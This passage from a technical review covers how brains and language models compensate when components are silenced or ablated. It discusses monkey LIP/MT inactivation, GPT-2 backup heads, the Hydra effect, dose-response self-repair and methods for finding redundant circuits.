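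In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. Across the sessions with a clear initial bias, they at first got only about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on that side, compared with 80–100% when it was on the other. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500. For the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was weaker in later sessions.

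Electrodes showed that the silenced neurons stayed quiet throughout. When the researchers offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side at the end of a session, both still strongly favoured the unaffected side. The monkeys had compensated, but apparently only on the task they had been practising.

The size of the recovery is uncertain. The within-session analysis includes only sessions that began with a significant bias, and sessions selected for an extreme start tend to look less extreme later. One monkey received 45 microlitres of muscimol in its first session and usually 20 after that, which may explain some of its improvement between sessions. But selection alone is unlikely to explain why the bias faded so consistently, and the other two monkeys that received muscimol also improved from session to session.

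Compensation is a less certain explanation of the earlier null result. An injection of only 8 microlitres had no effect on behaviour in one of the monkeys, and Katz and colleagues had used 7.4 on average. But this was the monkey's fourth session, and it may have adapted by then. Katz and colleagues saw no deficit even early on, so any compensation in their monkeys must have been almost immediate. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest, without direct tests of either idea, that neurons at the edge of the silenced region could have taken over quickly, and that the more conspicuous motion in the earlier study may have given the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence.

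The bias shows that LIP affects decisions, but not whether LIP accumulates the evidence for them. Silencing an area that merely made one side of space more attractive could produce the same bias. But LIP in the intact hemisphere also represents the evidence for both choices, so silencing LIP in one hemisphere might produce mainly a bias even if LIP does accumulate evidence.

These results also show why mutual manipulability is a poor test of irrelevance. Silencing LIP changed the monkeys' choices at trial 50 but hardly changed them at trial 500. As Jeurissen and colleagues put it, "causation does not imply necessity", so it would be odd to conclude from the later result that LIP no longer belonged to the mechanism by which an intact monkey decides.

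### An idle area or a replaced one

Compensation can hide even the contribution of MT, whose importance for judging motion is well established. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, made small groups of MT neurons sensitive to light, so that a laser could suppress them while the monkey watched the moving dots. They turned the laser on in a random half of trials. In the first 500 trials of a session, suppression biased the monkeys' choices away from the neurons' preferred direction when the display lasted less than about 350 milliseconds. The bias disappeared on longer trials, although the laser suppressed the neurons just as much at the start of those trials. It also wore off later in the session, although the suppression did not. Someone who tested only long displays, or only the end of each session, would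 have found almost no bias.

Recording alone would also have been misleading, because LIP had the higher choice probability but silencing it had much less effect than silencing MT. Activity can be correlated with a decision because it helps to produce the decision, or because it reflects feedback from another area where the decision has already formed.

Silencing an area tests whether behaviour depends on it after any compensation has taken place. With muscimol, testing usually starts well after the infusion has begun, so the experiment can miss any contribution that the brain compensates for in the meantime. Silencing with a laser shortens that delay to a fraction of a second. If the effect of silencing fades while the area remains silent, the area was contributing and something has replaced it. If there is no effect even at the start, the area may not have been contributing, or something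 may have replaced it too quickly to detect.

In the second case, the experimenter would have to block the compensation. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes imaging studies in which silencing LIP on one side raised activity in several other areas of both hemispheres, which makes those areas natural candidates for the replacement. Silencing them along with LIP would not show whether they or LIP normally performed the function. The experimenter would need to hold them at their ordinary level of activity, which is much harder in a brain than in a network.

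Ablating part of a trained language model differs from these experiments because the model's weights are frozen. If each prompt is run separately, the model cannot learn from one to the next, so an ablation has the same effect on a prompt whether it is run first or five-hundredth. The model cannot recover over hundreds of trials, as the monkeys did, unless someone trains it further after the ablation. It can compensate only while processing a prompt, and the experimenter can block this by rerunning the prompt with the compensating heads held at their original values.

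## Experiments that remove one component at a time

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small compensates for ablations on the naming task. When they removed the three name mover heads, other heads that do not normally copy the name began copying it to the output. They called these backup name movers. Gong and colleagues count eight of them and credit them with keeping the loss down to 0.28 out of 2.57.

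Wang and colleagues also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to the right name, as the name movers do, but lower its logit. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.) They speculated that these two heads help the model hedge, which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes during training. Later experiments connected these heads with the recovery.

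### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts to complete, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared two measures of each layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with one from another prompt and lets the later layers recompute.

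In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. It should be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information they might need. To find out why it was smaller, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Several late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the top prediction, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

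Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. This figure is for one token's logit, not the model's whole output. At the early layers, the size of the response was only weakly related to the ablated layer's direct effect. Other attention layers contributed considerably to the recovery when an early layer was ablated, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from weaker erasure.

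Wang and colleagues suggested that backups result from dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They conjecture that training sometimes damages components even without dropout, which would reward robustness in the same way, but they did not test this.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a small model, y = x + f(x, u), where x normally equals the input u. In pure erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. In pure self-repair, f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise, so y equals u whether x is left alone or set to 0. Setting x to 0 therefore changes nothing in either case. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acted in the intact network or the one that compensates, and they suggest using Halpern's theory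 of actual causation to decide. On Halpern's modified definition, x is a cause in both cases, because y would change if x were set to 0 while f kept its original value. The cases still differ in the intact network, where f cancels x in erasure but does nothing in self-repair.

### A head that suppresses the predicted word

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined erasure in detail by studying what head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because words that have already appeared tend to reappear. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this kind of suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

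In the naming task, head 10.7 suppresses the name movers' prediction of "Mary" because "Mary" has already appeared in the sentence. Removing the name movers leaves less of a prediction to suppress, so the head lowers the logit of "Mary" by less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct effect rose after the ablation. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total rise.

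The backup heads respond differently. They have no large negative effect in the intact model, and they raise the logit of a name when they attend to it. They attend to a name less while the name movers are copying it, and after the ablation they attend to it more and copy it themselves. It is not clear what they are responding to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", most backups' contributions barely changed, so the backups are probably responding to another part of that output.

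### Other sources of recovery

The naming task and the factual prompts are both narrow. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads on a broad sample of training text, in models from several families. They measured recovery as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

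Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was usually partial and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all the self-repair, and identified two that contribute.

One is layer normalization. Before a model converts the final residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. A head that favours the correct token often writes in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. S then falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

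Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This is less than half the expected loss of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. To the extent that normalization is responsible, looking for a component that substitutes for the head would be a mistake.

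The other mechanism is a weakening of erasure, as in Chinchilla, but Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, for example, the most responsive of the final MLP's 11,008 neurons made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

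Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation for backups. Several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one doing it and leaving a signal that it is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job. In support, they report that the backup name movers copy names on some other texts without any ablation, and also when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. "Backup" would then describe a head's role in one task, not a special kind of head. But heads that attend to the previous token, or that continue repeated sequences, do not seem to have replacements, so the explanation probably does not apply to every job.

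Partial recovery may do limited harm when researchers only want to know which heads matter for a task. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when an ablation understates their effects. Researchers are more likely to misclassify components near the cut-off and those whose loss the network fully compensates for.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

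These studies, all from 2022 to 2024, mostly compared a network with a component to the same network without it. This comparison cannot show whether a compensator switches on when the component is gone or responds in proportion to how much of the component's signal is missing. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this by varying that signal in steps.

The experiments used four instruction-tuned models from different families: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in Paris". The score was the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average logit of the tokens for the wrong one.

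In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two neurons. When Ahmad and colleagues gave these core neurons the values they take on the partner statement, the score fell by 53–57%. They then examined 81 directions in later layers, most of them single neurons, that could receive the core neurons' signal. They chose these directions from the weights alone, because each one raises or lowers the logits of words related to truth or falsity.

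They describe any intervention on a core neuron as a dose, λ. If the intervention sets the neuron to v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the statement and on its partner, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement. For example, if a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, then m is 4 and Δ is −4 for the true statement. Leaving the neuron at 6 is a dose of +1. Setting it to 4 is a dose of 0, which removes the difference between true and false. Setting it to 2 is a dose of −1, which gives it the signal for a false statement.

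Zero ablation does not remove this neuron's signal about whether the statement is true. On the true statement, it is a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2, which reverses and doubles the signal. On the false statement, Δ is +4, so the same ablation is a dose of +2, which strengthens the neuron's original signal.

Mean ablation is closer to a dose of 0 on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. But the formula divides by Δ, so the dose can be large for a pair of statements on which the neuron has similar values. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. Resampling from the same set of statements gives a dose near +1 or near −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind. Ahmad and colleagues argue that some of the apparent noise in self-repair comes from these uncontrolled doses.

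### A straight-line response

To measure what a later direction contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to that dose, then also replaced the direction's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement at the same dose. The direction's contribution, E, is the amount by which this second replacement lowers the score. If E is positive, the direction was supporting the right verdict, and if E is negative, it was opposing it. For doses between −1 and +1, they found that E roughly follows a straight line:

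E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is how strongly the direction's contribution depends on the core's signal. The intercept, own, is the direction's contribution when that signal is absent, and it can differ between true and false statements. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

For one neuron in Mistral's last layer, own is about −0.39 and γ is about −0.40. In the intact model, the line gives a contribution of −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, close to the measured values of −0.77 on true statements and −0.75 on false ones, so the neuron opposes the right verdict. The line gives −0.39 at a dose of 0 and roughly zero at a dose of −1. A researcher who removed the core's signal would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might conclude that the neuron was compensating for the loss, when it would only be opposing the right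 verdict less.

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. Ahmad and colleagues say that 68 directions follow the law, but they are counting detectable slopes. Showing that the response is close to a straight line requires other evidence.

The main evidence that the response is close to linear comes from doses held back from the fit. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range, and explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A compensator with a sharp switch would have stayed flat and then jumped. But the response is not exactly linear, because joining the neighbouring measured points predicted the held-back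 values better than the fitted lines did. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off for most directions and the linear relationship no longer holds.

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the model's fixed weights reflect the slopes. They compared the vector that a core neuron writes into the residual stream with the vectors through which each later direction reads from the stream. Slopes tended to be larger when these vectors were better aligned, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the slope reflects a connection formed in training and is not just a product of the intervention. However, the alignment does not predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, and it is about as closely related to the direction's contribution in the intact model as to its slope.

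Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the examined rise in contributions. This does not necessarily conflict with Rushing and Nanda's much higher estimate, because removing an attention head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for another natural one may not.

### Whether compensators were already active

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that compensators already oppose the core's signal in the intact model. On this account, an ablation releases an existing effect without recruiting anything new. Their measurements support this for many of the directions in the four larger models, including the neuron in Mistral, which lowered the score before any intervention. The base versions of these models, which had no instruction training, responded the same way.

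To see whether the law extended to the best-known case of self-repair, they applied the same method to GPT-2 small's naming task, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit are in later layers, where the core's signal can reach them. Seven followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes:

| Head | Role on the naming task | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Lowers the right name's logit | −0.886 |
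| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 |

The other suppressing head, 11.10, at first gave a curved response. It receives much of the core's signal through 10.7, and its response became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the core. Two backups had slopes too close to zero to detect.

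The table also shows why a negative slope is weaker evidence than the word "counterweight" suggests. Head 10.0 is one of the three name movers and supports the right answer in the intact model. Its negative slope means only that it contributes more when the signal from the other two weakens. An idle backup can have a negative slope too. In the backup pair described earlier, a2 = 1 − a1, so the second unit's activation falls linearly as the first unit's rises, yet it is zero on the ordinary run.

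Whether a compensator was opposing the answer therefore depends on its contribution in the intact model, which is own + γ, and not on γ alone. For head 10.7 this contribution was clearly negative, since Wang and colleagues had already found that the head lowers the score. For the backups, McDougall and colleagues found no large negative effect. Ahmad and colleagues think that the ablation merely released an already active connection in the backups too. That may be right in the sense that these heads were already sensitive to the name movers, but it doesn't show that they were already lowering the score.

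Ahmad and colleagues also concede that their results do not rule out a component that has almost no connection to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. Their evidence covers a limited range of cases. The four larger models did one task, scored at a single token, and the directions studied in them all had recognizable links to words about truth. Some counterweights ended up supporting the right verdict, but outside Llama most of these reversals came only at doses beyond −1, where the law does not apply. In GPT-2 small there were only ten heads to study, and two of the seven that followed the law stopped following it when the researchers left the intact run out of the fit.

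### Release and replacement

A null result can also occur because a later component was already offsetting the effect of the one removed. Suppose a head adds 3 to the answer's score, a later head subtracts 3 in response, and other components add 2, for a total of 2. Removing the first head also removes the later head's response, so the score is still 2. The later head was active before the removal, but it was not a substitute for the first head because it lowered the answer's score.

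Now suppose that the first head adds 3, the later head adds nothing, and other components add 2, so the score is 5. If removing the first head makes the later head add 3, the score stays at 5. This is preemption, because here the later head contributed nothing until the first was removed.

In both cases, removing the earlier head while holding the later head at its original value lowers the score by 3. This shows that the earlier head was contributing, but not what kind of compensator hid its contribution. Removing only the later head distinguishes the two cases, because the score rises from 2 to 5 in the first case and stays at 5 in the second. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test when they measured direct effects. They replaced what heads 10.7 and 11.10 sent to the output with values from a sentence about other names, and the score went up.

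The difference also matters for explaining the answer. In the preemption case, the first head supplied 3 of the 5 points on the ordinary run, so an account of how the network reached its answer has to include that head. In the first case, the head also added 3 points, but the later head cancelled them. The remaining 2 points came from other components, so an explanation of the answer would mainly have to cite those components.

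GPT-2 small seems to recover through both weaker suppression and backup heads. The suppressing heads opposed "Mary" before the ablation, and their weaker opposition afterwards accounts for 39% of the recovery McDougall and colleagues measured. Much of the rest comes from backups, which Gong and colleagues call dormant and Ahmad and colleagues regard as already active. Both descriptions could be true of the same head if the name movers' signal keeps it from copying the name until the ablation removes them. That head would already be sensitive to the name movers on the ordinary run, but it would not help produce "Mary".

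## Experiments that intervene on several components together

Removing the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small lowers its score on the naming task by 0.28, and removing the eight backups instead lowers it by 0.30. When Gong and colleagues removed all eleven heads, the score fell by 1.30, about half of its original 2.57. This drop is 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone, which was 0.67. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum.

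Knowing which heads to remove together is difficult. GPT-2 small has about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven heads, and Wang and colleagues found the backups only because they had already identified the name movers and could remove those first.

### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting from heads already known to matter, which they call the primary set. Their method, conditional co-ablation, removes every other head twice, once with the primary set in place and once without it. It then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows:

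d(u) = z₀ − z_u

d(u | S) = z_S − z_(S+u)

score(u) = E(d(u | S)) − E(d(u))

Here S is the primary set and u is the head under test. z₀ is the intact network's list of logits for the vocabulary, and the subscripts on the other lists show which heads are missing. E measures the size of a change in logits as its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact network, averaged over prompts. Raising every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities, and E is zero for such a change.

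If removing a head has an effect of size 0.5 both times, its score is 0, however important the head is. If the effect grows from 0.01 to 0.40, the score is 0.39. The score does not include the effect's direction, so it does not show whether the head helps or harms the right answer.

Gong and colleagues prove that the first measurement alone can be useless for finding a backup. Suppose a network's logits are

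z = z_base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is a pattern of logits that favours the right answer, q is 1 with the primary set in place and 0 without it, and b is the backup's activation, which is normally 1. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the equation. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup changes nothing and neither does a small adjustment to it. The same is true of n. Once someone removes the primary set, the bracket equals b. Removing the backup now takes the bracket from 1 to 0, while removing n still does nothing.

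Any score computed only from a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network must therefore be the same for the backup and the irrelevant component, n. Someone who examined the intact network's connections could still tell them apart, because of the two, only the backup is connected to the output.

Gong and colleagues tested how well each method ranked the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small above the other 133 candidate heads. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup, so guessing scores 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method applied to the intact network. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, which suggests that much of the gain comes from comparing effects before and after the removal. However,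 four of the top eight heads ranked by conditional co-ablation were not known backups.

Two other ways of ranking heads, both using only the intact network, scored much higher than 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name scored 0.96, though this requires knowing what a name mover does. The result therefore favours conditional co-ablation over standard attribution scores, but not over every method of studying the intact network.

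The method also depends on the choice of primary set. One name mover was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the result to 0.74. Sets of three wrong heads that lowered the score by a similar amount averaged only about 0.40, so the ranking reflects more than how badly the network was disrupted.

Evidence from other models is weaker, partly because nobody has a list of their backups. In eight models that had to continue repeated sequences, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads along with ten more that their method selected. This always did more damage than removing ten random heads instead. However, removing heads selected by the attribution method that had scored 0.665 on the backups did slightly more damage than removing those selected by Gong and colleagues' method, on average across model families.

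A high score shows that a head matters once the primary set is gone, just as a standby generator matters once the mains fail. Showing that a head contributed to a particular answer requires evidence from a run in which the primary set was working.

Intervening on other components can even reverse a component's effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched the 118 heads outside the published naming circuit with values from a sentence about three unrelated names. This lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit's 26 heads were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when those 26 were already patched. Patching all 144 heads therefore lowered the score by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from patching the 26 alone. Someone who tested the 118 heads only after patching the circuit would conclude that they lower the score, although they raise it in the intact model.

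### Holding the other heads still

In a test that bears more directly on the ordinary run, Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the eight known backup heads at the values they had in the intact network. The score fell by 0.85, compared with 0.28 when these backups could respond. In Halpern's terms, the backups served as witnesses, and the result supports the view that the name movers were contributing in the ordinary run.

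Even 0.85 is far below the 2.52 that the name movers directly added to the score in the intact network. The 133 heads outside both groups also responded to the removal. When nothing was frozen, they went from lowering the score by 0.77 to raising it by 0.39. These heads could still compensate when the backups were frozen.

Freezing is less useful for deciding which heads are backups. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation produced a loss of 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random heads. But freezing eight heads chosen by the 0.665 method produced a loss of 1.36, though none was a known backup. One possible reason is that freezing also prevents suppressive heads from easing off, so a large loss could come from this effect as well as from blocking a replacement.

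In the later *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues built witnesses into the definition of a noising effect:

Noising effect with witnesses = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

W is a set of later components that the experimenter holds at their values on the normal prompt. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the ordinary noising effect.

Including witnesses reverses the order of importance of the name movers and the backups in the naming task. Without witnesses, patching the backups lowered the score by 0.74, and patching the name movers lowered it by 0.14. With witnesses, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

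These last two figures are averages over many sets of patched components and many sets of witnesses, because researchers rarely know which components to hold fixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this average a witness-integrated set effect. Halpern's definition instead requires at least one suitable set of witnesses that makes the output depend on the candidate. An average can be small even if one choice of witnesses reveals a large effect, and it changes with how the experimenter draws the sets. The 1.16 is evidence that the output tends to depend on the name movers when other heads cannot respond, but it does not show whether they were an actual cause on any particular prompt.

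Trying every set of components is impossible in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also trained an algorithm, JuntaLearner, to find sets with large effects. In all three models they tried, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them gave better circuits than training on single heads. But holding all eligible witnesses fixed made the circuits worse on every measure in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the resulting circuits did less damage to other tasks relative to the target task, but the other two measures got worse.

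Vaidyanathan and colleagues evaluated the finished circuits with no witnesses held fixed, so their measures reflect what happens after the rest of the network has compensated. A head that contributed a lot to the output but is easy to replace may score low on such measures. The measures are therefore more useful for disabling a behaviour than for explaining how it came about, and the results do not show that witnesses are a poor guide to what produced an output.

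Holding witnesses fixed has its own drawback. In GPT-2 small, the backups contribute little because the name movers are active. If an experimenter silences the name movers but holds the backups at their original values, later layers receive a combination of values that may never occur on a real prompt, so their response could be an artefact of the intervention. Holding every later component fixed too would remove most of this problem, since only the final normalization could then respond. But the experiment would then measure only the name movers' direct effect and miss anything they contributed through other components.

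### Whether the backups were dormant

The noising effect of 0.74 is hard to reconcile with Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant, because replacing the values of heads that were doing nothing should have had no effect. A dormant head could show an effect only if its replacement value actively pushed the model toward the wrong name.

Gong and colleagues' own measurements make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. In the intact model, the eight backups together added 0.57 directly to the score (by coincidence, the same number as the loss from freezing them), more than a fifth as much as the name movers added. Removing the name movers roughly tripled the backups' direct contribution, to 1.68.

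The group total also conceals large differences between heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports the noising effect of individual backups before and after the name movers were patched:

| Backup heads | Effect with the name movers intact | Effect with the name movers patched |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 | Helpful or harmful to the same degree in both conditions | Changed by at most 0.02 |
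| 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.24 |

Two more backups, 10.6 and 11.9, became more helpful by 0.10 and 0.07.

Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 hardly behave like backups, since their effects do not depend on whether the name movers are working. Head 10.2 comes closest to a substitute that takes over when needed. Head 11.2 lowered the score before the intervention and raised it afterwards, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' view that compensators oppose the signal in the intact model. Head 10.2 does not fit this view, because it already helped slightly before the intervention. All these effects were measured with later heads free to recompute, so they do not isolate what each head added. They still suggest that "backup" covers several kinds of behaviour and that it is a mistake to call the whole group dormant.

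### Sorting connections into gates

Noising and denoising can reveal how components depend on one another even when the experimenter patches one at a time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that the two effects differ by an interaction term:

Noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

Interaction = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′, M(a′))

The interaction measures how much M's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Restoring name mover head 9.9 on the altered sentence raised the score by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Patching it on the normal sentence lowered the score by only 0.29. The interaction is therefore about −2.28, as expected if other heads can make up for the loss of 9.9.

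The heads that detect repeated names show the opposite pattern. These heads and two related groups total nine heads, all of which ranked among the 26 most important by noising. Only one ranked that high by denoising, because restoring a single such head has little effect unless the heads that use its signal also have the other inputs they need. Using denoising to avoid missing the name movers would therefore miss most of the heads that supply the information about which name to copy.

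In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this contrast to classify connections between components. Their AND and OR gates work like Heimersheim and Nanda's two toy circuits. In an AND gate, only noising a single input has an effect, and in an OR gate, only denoising one does. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount, so noising and denoising both have an effect. They therefore run one search by noising and another by denoising. They label a connection AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search does, and ADDER if both do.

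A test of the gate labels in GPT-2 small removed either one or two connections into the same component. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, and for ADDER gates, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one. In a comparison with Wang and colleagues' circuit, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, which makes sense if those components are interchangeable, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from components with different functions.

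However, the labels depend on how the two searches are set up. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues address this by making both searches return about the same number of connections, a convention that need not match the network. The proportions of the gates also varied with the search method, so they are weak evidence of how common redundancy is.

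This classification can miss an idle backup. Suppose a backup outputs zero on both the normal and altered prompts, because the main component is active on the first and there is nothing to copy on the second. Noising or denoising the backup then replaces zero with zero, so neither search finds it. The main component appears only in the denoising search and is labeled OR, but the OR gate's other input, the backup, is missing. Finding the backup requires removing the main component first, as conditional co-ablation does.

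### Several circuits for one behaviour

OR gates also help explain why a search may not find a unique circuit. A circuit needs only one input to each OR gate to reproduce the network's output, so a search that favours small circuits may discard the others. The input it keeps may depend on the order of the search or its random starting point. Chen and colleagues found that searches using both noising and denoising gave more consistent circuits across repeated runs than those using noising alone.

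Equally successful circuits can differ greatly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents two circuits in a language model that both achieve perfect accuracy on the naming task. Only 4.1% of all the parts in the two circuits belong to both.

Circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, which had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They searched for circuits using tokens from different frequency bands in the training data and repeated each search three times. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the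 circuits' performance. Many of the remaining differences seem to have come from the search rather than the models.

In very small networks, researchers can check every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models do far more than compute XOR, so these counts may not carry over to them, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask why larger networks would not also have many explanations.

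They also question whether explanations need to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any circuit that lets them do so. Uniqueness matters more to someone asking how the network produced a particular output, but even then two circuits can both be part of the answer. If both were active, they are like two shots that were each enough to kill, and an account that mentions only one is incomplete but not false.

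The usual test of a circuit removes everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. The remaining components then receive different inputs from their normal ones, and some may be backups that become active only because other components were removed. The circuit could therefore reproduce the behaviour perfectly without having produced it in the intact network. One check would be to compare each component's activation in the isolated circuit with its activation in an ordinary run of the intact network. If they match, the circuit's success is much better evidence that its components played the same role in the intact network.

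### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons instead of relying on a search. The study built on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from the correct "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons such an effect needs and whether different neurons could produce it.

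Yavuz used three smaller models and questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and overwrote their values with those they had when the model was given only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the models rank the intermediate answer above the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting twelve random neurons never did.

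The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. On some other questions, a single neuron was enough. Yavuz also looked for pairs of subsets that had no neurons in common but could each flip the answer:

| Model | Questions where all twelve neurons flipped the answer | Of those, questions with disjoint subsets that each flipped it |
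|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

If overwriting either subset of components is enough to lose "Scar", then that answer depended on the original values of both subsets, so neither was a backup that could produce it without the other. Either overwrite is also enough to produce "Simba", so when the experimenter overwrites both subsets at once, the new answer has two sufficient causes.

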